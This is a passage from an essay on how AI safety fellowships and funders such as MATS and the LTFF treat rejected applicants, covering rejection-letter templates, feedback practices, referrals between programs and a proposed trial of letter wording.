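Accounts like these suffer from survivorship bias. People who leave for a different career are harder to hear from than people who stay, because they have little reason to return to a forum they no longer read. Suppose 100 people are rejected, 30 keep trying and 70 leave for good. If one in ten of those who stay writes about it, and only one in 70 of those who leave, there will be three stories of persistence for every story of leaving, even though most people left.

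The opposite bias exists too. A commenter on the 2019 post said that people who write about their rejections are likely to be outliers. The applicant agreed that they didn't know anyone else who had applied for so many positions, though several people had written privately about similar experiences. Ávila published before hearing back from the remaining programs because getting a job might have removed the motivation to write. The record is probably also missing people who were rejected once, found something else they liked and never thought much about it.

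Applicants who do write about rejection may hold back, and those who hope to reapply have the most reason to. The 2019 applicant removed their name once the post began to spread, and Ávila deleted a section about their background after realising it might identify them. Someone rejected from an effective altruism conference discussed it with 15 to 20 people in the movement, and about 80% of them were wary of saying anything that might upset a large organisation.

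## Rejection letters, feedback and help for near misses

A program puts most of what it tells rejected applicants in a single email. In 2026, an organiser at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub began collecting these emails from colleagues, other applicants and the programs themselves. The collection covered 20 organisations at first and 26 by September, including MATS, SPAR, Constellation and ML4Good. The organiser used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find what the emails had in common.

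Almost every organisation told people to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses, and many mentioned 80,000 Hours. Organisations also commonly suggested publishing some work, for example on GitHub or a blog, so that the next reviewer has something to look at. A few sent only a couple of generic sentences with no suggestions.

The collection is better evidence of what programs can do than of how often they do it. It came through one person's network, and the organiser didn't publish the letters, so nobody else can check Claude's counts. One letter can also give the wrong idea of an organisation, because a program that writes two lines after the first screen may write a page to someone it has interviewed.

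"Apply again" is good advice for near misses, but when every rejected applicant gets it, near misses can't tell from it that they came close. In the earlier model, encouraging everyone to return didn't help a program with a fixed number of places. Recommending BlueDot courses has a similar problem. It helps newcomers who haven't heard of the courses, but the organiser points out that it frustrates applicants who have already taken them all. A commenter with experience of high-volume recruitment added that anyone who reaches a late round is probably well past being a newcomer.

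### Programs that do more

Several programs vary what they send or follow up afterwards:

| Organisation | What some or all rejected applicants get |
|---|---|
| Constellation | A description of what it looks for and what made past applicants stand out, with advice by track and level of preparation |
| MARS | A second email about a month later, with more information and encouragement |
| MATS | Different letters at different stages, with long comments on the work test for at least one third-stage applicant |
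| Lateral Workshop | A separate email telling the top applicants that they were top applicants |
| SPAR | A separate letter for a top 10% |
| ML4Good | One of seven letters, depending on the reason for the rejection |
| Horizon | For the top few, an expenses-paid workshop in Washington, $400 of credit for application reviews and a place on talent lists |

ML4Good's seven rejection letters cover most of the kinds of rejected applicant described at the start. It puts near misses on a waitlist, points people who chose the wrong stream to a better one, and invites overqualified applicants to teach. The letters share a structure, so most of the work is in writing them the first time. Somebody still has to decide which letter each person gets, and a near miss who receives the wrong one may be worse off than with a generic email.

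The letters from Lateral Workshop and SPAR should take very little work, because a program that has ranked its applicants already knows who came close. Horizon's workshop takes much more, but it gives people useful things, including contacts. The organiser suggests a convention where the best rejected applicants from many programs could meet organisations that might want them, but admits that it could be a dumb idea and that both sides might stay away. A regular online event would be an easier way to find out whether they would come.

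Language models wrote much of the feedback that the MATS applicant received. Using a model makes long comments practical, but its criticisms may have little to do with why the mentor chose someone else. The feedback would be more trustworthy if the mentor first wrote down the main reason for the rejection and the model only expanded on it.

MATS already has each applicant's grade on each rubric, so it could also send an automatic email to applicants rejected at the composite score stage, telling them which grade was lowest. This would be most useful to people with very low scores. Near the cutoff, where the score is less reliable, a precise-looking grade could mislead people. Some applicants would also rewrite their CVs to score better on the rubric.

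### Two templates and a grid

The organiser thinks every program should have at least two rejection letters, one for near misses and one for people who need a lot more preparation. Claude helped write a template for each, based on the collection. The Lisbon AI Safety Hub will use them for its own fellowship, and other programs are free to copy them.

The general letter suggests things to start on right away and invites the recipient to meetups, online lectures and the next round. The letter for near misses tells them they were among the strongest applicants, explains what the Hub weighs most heavily, and invites them to a hackathon, a short event where people build a project together.

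Both letters are clearly better than two generic sentences, but the general one tells recipients not to read much into the result because the Hub has turned away people it would have been "glad to work with". That is true of the near misses, who get the other letter. Somebody who needs a year of preparation could easily conclude that they almost got in and apply again with the same CV. Telling them what most successful applicants had done beforehand would be more useful.

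The near-miss letter tells applicants that they stood out on some of the Hub's criteria, but not which ones. In Yin and colleagues' model of repeated failure, people improve by keeping what worked, which suggests that this omission matters. A reviewer could mark one strength and one weakness on a checklist in about a minute.

A MATS fellow who had received several rejections before getting in also complained that programs often tell applicants their profile was impressive, which is nice to hear but sounds hollow when nothing supports it. The fellow advised programs to leave the sentence out unless it is true.

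To help programs redirect people, the organiser also made a grid that sorts opportunities by track and by how ready an applicant should be. A shortened version looks like this:

| Readiness | Technical research | Policy and governance | Operations, communications and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Competitive, usually full-time | MATS, Astra | Horizon, RAND's fellowship | Jobs, founding an organisation |
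| 2. A first project with a mentor | SPAR, ERA, Pivotal | GovAI, Talos | Tarbell (journalism), Pathfinder (university groups) |
| 1. A structured introduction | ML4Good, BlueDot's alignment course | BlueDot's governance course | Lens Academy |
| 0. Open to anyone now | Hackathons, self-study | Policy consultations | Writing online, running a local event |

The grid distinguishes applying in the wrong field from applying at the wrong level, which a simple ranking of programs would confuse. An experienced lawyer who applies for an engineering fellowship needs to move across the grid to a program in a different field, and a student who has never done research probably needs to move down to a more introductory one.

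Claude helped fill in the grid, and the organiser calls the placements partly a matter of feel. One commenter thought it was "wild" to put SPAR in the same box as ERA, which is full-time and paid. Moving down a row doesn't always improve the odds, since Pivotal accepts a smaller share of its applicants than MATS does. A MATS near miss would probably have a much better chance at Pivotal than the average applicant there, but a letter that presents Pivotal as the easier option would set that person up for another disappointment. Listing each program's acceptance rate and weekly hours would fix much of the problem.

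### Why programs hold back

Time is the most obvious reason programs don't give rejected applicants individual feedback. At 15 minutes per person, MATS could have written to everyone on its summer 2026 waitlist in about 16 hours. Writing to everyone who got an interview or a work test would have taken about 98 hours, and writing to all 2,077 people without an offer about 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work. The time seems easy to justify for the waitlist but not for everyone without an offer.

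Some employers therefore give more feedback at each later stage. *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online Team* describes how a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism gives people rejected early only a broad reason, such as too little relevant experience. Those who do a work trial get one or two paragraphs, and those who reach the final stage get about a page. Comic Relief, a British charity that makes grants, has tried giving individual feedback to the strongest applicants it rejected at the first stage.

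Feedback also has to be specific to be worth sending. The British Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's *Acting on feedback* describes a survey in which most of the foundation's unsuccessful applicants didn't find its feedback helpful and wanted to know exactly why it had turned them down.

Giving applicants specific reasons for rejection carries some legal risk. The commenter with recruitment experience warned that in some countries, feedback could suggest that an employer had discriminated unlawfully. They suggested instead telling all applicants what the strong and weak applications looked like. A program might explain that strong candidates identified the main risks in a scenario and put their responses in a workable order, while weak ones missed most of the risks. Applicants can then compare their own answers with the explanation, and the program only has to write it once. The explanation gives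 away part of the test, so a program that normally reuses its questions would have to write new ones.

### What grantmakers tell the people they reject

Funders reject newcomers too. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to people and projects, mostly in AI safety in its later years. According to EA Funds, which ran it, it made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026.

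In 2023 the LTFF received about 911 applications and funded 196, according to a fund manager's reply to *Grantmakers should give more feedback*. Most of the people it turned down got little explanation. One fund manager said requests for feedback had overwhelmed the fund, so it offered feedback only when a manager was keen to give it. Another wrote fairly detailed comments for an applicant but was persuaded not to send them, and later thought that not sending them was probably right.

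In *Hamp's Shortform*, Hamp describes applying to EA Funds for a small grant after almost a year of volunteering as a community builder. Hamp got a generic rejection email that also asked for feedback on the application process, and found this "extremely demotivating".

*Grantmakers should give more feedback* quotes an argument against detailed feedback that Linch, an LTFF manager, made when new to the job. Linch argued that quick comments rarely improve someone's plans, and that applicants may take them too seriously because they come from a funder. Changing a plan properly takes several conversations, and that time could go towards finding or making better grants. Linch also wrote that when a project was within the fund's scope, the problem was usually the person or their fit with the project, which is awkward to explain in an email.

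That is a fairly strong argument against several follow-up calls with every rejected applicant. But as the founder of a national effective altruism group points out in the reply, it doesn't justify giving no feedback, or only one sentence on request, which the founder says is the practice at another of the EA Funds. The founder thinks unexplained rejections make people feel disrespected and can drive them away, but bases this on conversations with other frustrated applicants, which don't show how many people left.

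One commenter said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, told them they weren't in the top part of its rejected applicants and so wouldn't get detailed feedback. This message took no extra work because the fund had already ranked the applications. The commenter dropped the project in that form and thinks that was the right decision. Linch's objections hardly apply to a message like this, because it doesn't tell anyone how to change their plans.

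The LTFF also tried describing its cutoff in public. *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) presents fictional applications that narrowly missed funding, each based on one to three real ones. Applicants could compare their own projects with these examples without the fund revealing anything about a real person. But people are not very good at judging their own applications, so some would have misjudged which side of the cutoff they were on.

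EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund promises quick, reliable responses and plans quarterly reports on what it funded and why. Those reports won't explain why other applications were rejected, and the launch announcement doesn't mention feedback for rejected applicants.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is for people who want to move into AI safety and similar work. The program plans to answer every application, and aims to do so within six weeks, but it doesn't promise to give reasons. It sometimes turns down promising people because they have found equivalent funding elsewhere. A rejection without a reason could easily mislead these applicants, which one added sentence of explanation would prevent.

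### Passing near misses to other programs

A near miss at one program may be the person another is looking for. The simplest way to connect them is a direct referral, in which the first program forwards the application with the applicant's permission.

The earlier model, whose figures are invented, gives a rough idea of how much referrals could help. In it, 30% of first-time applicants are strong, compared with 74% of those rejected after their first interview. If the second program decides independently of the first, the people referred to it would have about a 15% chance of getting in, roughly twice the 7.4% chance of an ordinary applicant. The advantage would be smaller if both programs missed the same people for the same reason.

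The MATS fellow who objected to hollow praise proposed that programs write letters of recommendation for some of the applicants they reject. Each letter would list the applicant's main strengths and weaknesses, explain why the program had no place for them, and recommend that other fellowships fast-track them. Reviewers elsewhere could spend less time on that application. Writing a letter takes longer than sending a rejection, so a program would write one only for people it really believed in. At half an hour each, letters for everyone on the MATS waitlist would take about 32 hours.

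The main objection to both ideas is that programs may not trust each other's selection. The organiser of the letter collection argues that programs which respect each other's graduates should also respect each other's near misses, but doubts that they would. Mentors want specific skills, and applicants may have written their original answers to suit a different fellowship. Referring applicants to the next interview therefore seems more realistic than referring them directly for a place. The fellow thinks the largest programs, such as MATS and Astra, would have to start doing this before smaller ones joined.

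Programs also have a reason not to refer their best near misses elsewhere, since they may want those applicants to reapply. Referrals would probably still help the field, because a near miss who finds a place now doesn't have to wait for the next round.

A shared database, such as Kairos's planned Talent Commons, would go further by letting many programs see the same applicants and how they had done. One of the collection's readers had already ticked a box to share their details with other organisations and was invited to apply for jobs as a result.

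Data protection law is one difficulty, because an applicant who sends a CV to one fellowship hasn't agreed to let ten others read the reviewers' comments. Even consent to share the application doesn't cover the verdict. A participant in a discussion of grantmaking was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. A simple rule would be to let applicants see and correct whatever the database holds on them.

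A database could also spread one program's mistake to all the others. Suppose a strong applicant has a 20% chance of an offer from each of three programs. If the programs decide independently, the applicant has a 49% chance of at least one offer. If the second and third follow the first, the chance stays at 20%.

Another organisation's rejection is sometimes informative. *Select examples of adverse selection*, by an LTFF contractor, warns newer donors that other funders may have had good reason to pass on a well-known project. This is a better argument for sharing concerns about someone's conduct than for sharing a low score on a noisy application. For ordinary selection, programs could record only near misses. Reviewers might then treat a missing entry as a bad sign, but it would mean fairly little if many people opted out.

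Grantmakers have recently gone further than fellowships in passing applications on to others. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF paid out 327 grants and referred two to other funders, according to its payout report. When the fund closed, it moved almost all its applications to a shared platform if the applicants had given permission. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that the LTFF may also pass promising applications, including some it has rejected, to the Transformative AI Fund, and that it will tell applicants whenever it does.

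The platform, Lightcone Commons, also takes in applications from two other sites. Funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money, so applicants don't have to approach each funder separately. But several funders can follow the same evaluator, so an applicant could lose several chances at once because of one popular evaluator's mistake. The platform has completed its first round, so its operators could now count how many projects won money after another funder had rejected them.

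### What research funders do for near misses

Research funders have tried or proposed four kinds of help, and the evidence for each is thin. The first is telling applicants how close they came, which both sides of the Dutch debate supported. The best evidence for it comes from Howell's study of startup competitions, because the Danish trial with rejected grant applicants is still running.

The second is a bridge grant, which pays a near-miss applicant to keep working and improve the proposal. In spring 2025, Canada's main health research funder received 2,814 applications and funded 435 in full, according to CIHR's *Project Grant* results. It also gave nine bridge grants averaging $100,000, about one for every 260 applications not funded in full. CIHR's *2016 Project Grant results* show that bridge grants were more common a decade earlier, when new investigators alone received 45.

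The study of six funders suggested that bridge grants might explain why near misses did so well at CIHR. That explanation looks doubtful for recent years because there were so few grants. Nobody seems to have compared near misses who got a bridge grant with similar people who didn't.

Bridge funding can also leave out the people who most need it. The University of Manitoba offers it to researchers whose CIHR applications failed, but only if they have held a CIHR project grant within the past three years. Carleton University also requires an earlier grant, from CIHR or a comparable foreign funder, and expects a competitive new application within a year, according to its *CIHR Bridge* page. These rules help established researchers through a gap but exclude anyone who narrowly missed a first grant, so they may even strengthen the Matthew effect.

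A fellowship could offer something similar on a much smaller scale. Three months at the MATS stipend would cost $19,200 per person, or about $1.2 million for a waitlist of 63. Computing credits and a monthly call with a mentor would cost far less. They would suit people with a salary or savings, but not those who stop pursuing AI safety work because they need an income.

The third kind of help is faster reconsideration. For its former awards to new investigators, CIHR reviewed some applications just below the funding line a second time and funded the best of them. The ERC offers more limited help by exempting near misses from its resubmission bans. A fellowship could let near misses skip the first form next time, which would save the applicant and the fellowship some hours. It should probably still ask what has changed, so that mentors aren't reading an old application.

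The fourth is a lottery among applicants near the cutoff. The study of six funders suggested this partly because a lottery creates a smaller gap in prestige between winners and losers. Near misses can also be told truthfully that luck decided the result, which seemed to make rejection easier for men in Piasenti and colleagues' experiment. A lottery would also give researchers a clean comparison of fellows and near misses. Even at MATS, a mentor who can't choose between two candidates for the last place could toss a coin. There appears to be no evidence yet on whether losing a funding lottery makes people more likely to reapply than an ordinary rejection does.

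### How a program could test its letters

No AI safety program is known to have tested whether its rejection letter changes the return rate. Until one does, the best choice is probably to send near misses a short letter with a truthful account of how far they got, one thing to improve and the date of the next round. This takes little effort, and experiments in other competitions mostly support giving accurate information. The gain may be modest, as it was in the earlier model when the program encouraged only near misses.

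A trial would be fairly easy to run. Before sending its decisions, the program would group rejected applicants by the stage they reached and randomly choose half of each group to get the current letter. The other half would get the same letter with a sentence added, for instance that they were among the top fifth of applicants. Every letter would be honest, unlike in the Indian staffing agency's trial.

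The main outcome would be the share of each half that applies again within a year. The program should also measure what share of everyone who got each letter later receives an offer or a place on a waitlist. Looking only at those who reapplied would introduce collider bias.

The number of people needed depends on how much difference the letter makes. Suppose that 40% would return after the current letter, which is the middle of the range estimated for MATS. The formula for comparing two shares, with the same settings as before, gives:

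| Return rate with the new letter | People per letter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 173 | 346 |
| 50% | 387 | 774 |
| 45% | 1,532 | 3,064 |

In summer 2026, 678 people reached the third stage at MATS without getting an offer. An experiment with one round of that size could detect a 15-point difference, and one with two rounds could detect a 10-point difference. Detecting a five-point difference would take more people than MATS rejected in the whole round, but Kairos, with 6,000 applications, could do it in one round. Comparing the effect on men and women would take considerably more people, but would be worth doing over several rounds because some of the earlier experiments found that men and women react differently.

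Applicants compare emails, so some people with the old letter would learn what the new one contained, which would make the new letter's effect look smaller than it is. The program should also write down in advance which outcomes it will measure, and publish the result even if the new letter makes no difference, because other programs would otherwise go on copying the letter.

Applicants who were far from being accepted need a separate trial with a different measure of success. A frank letter might persuade some of them to take a course or finish a project before applying again. That would lower their reapplication rate, even if the letter helped them more than another invitation to reapply would.
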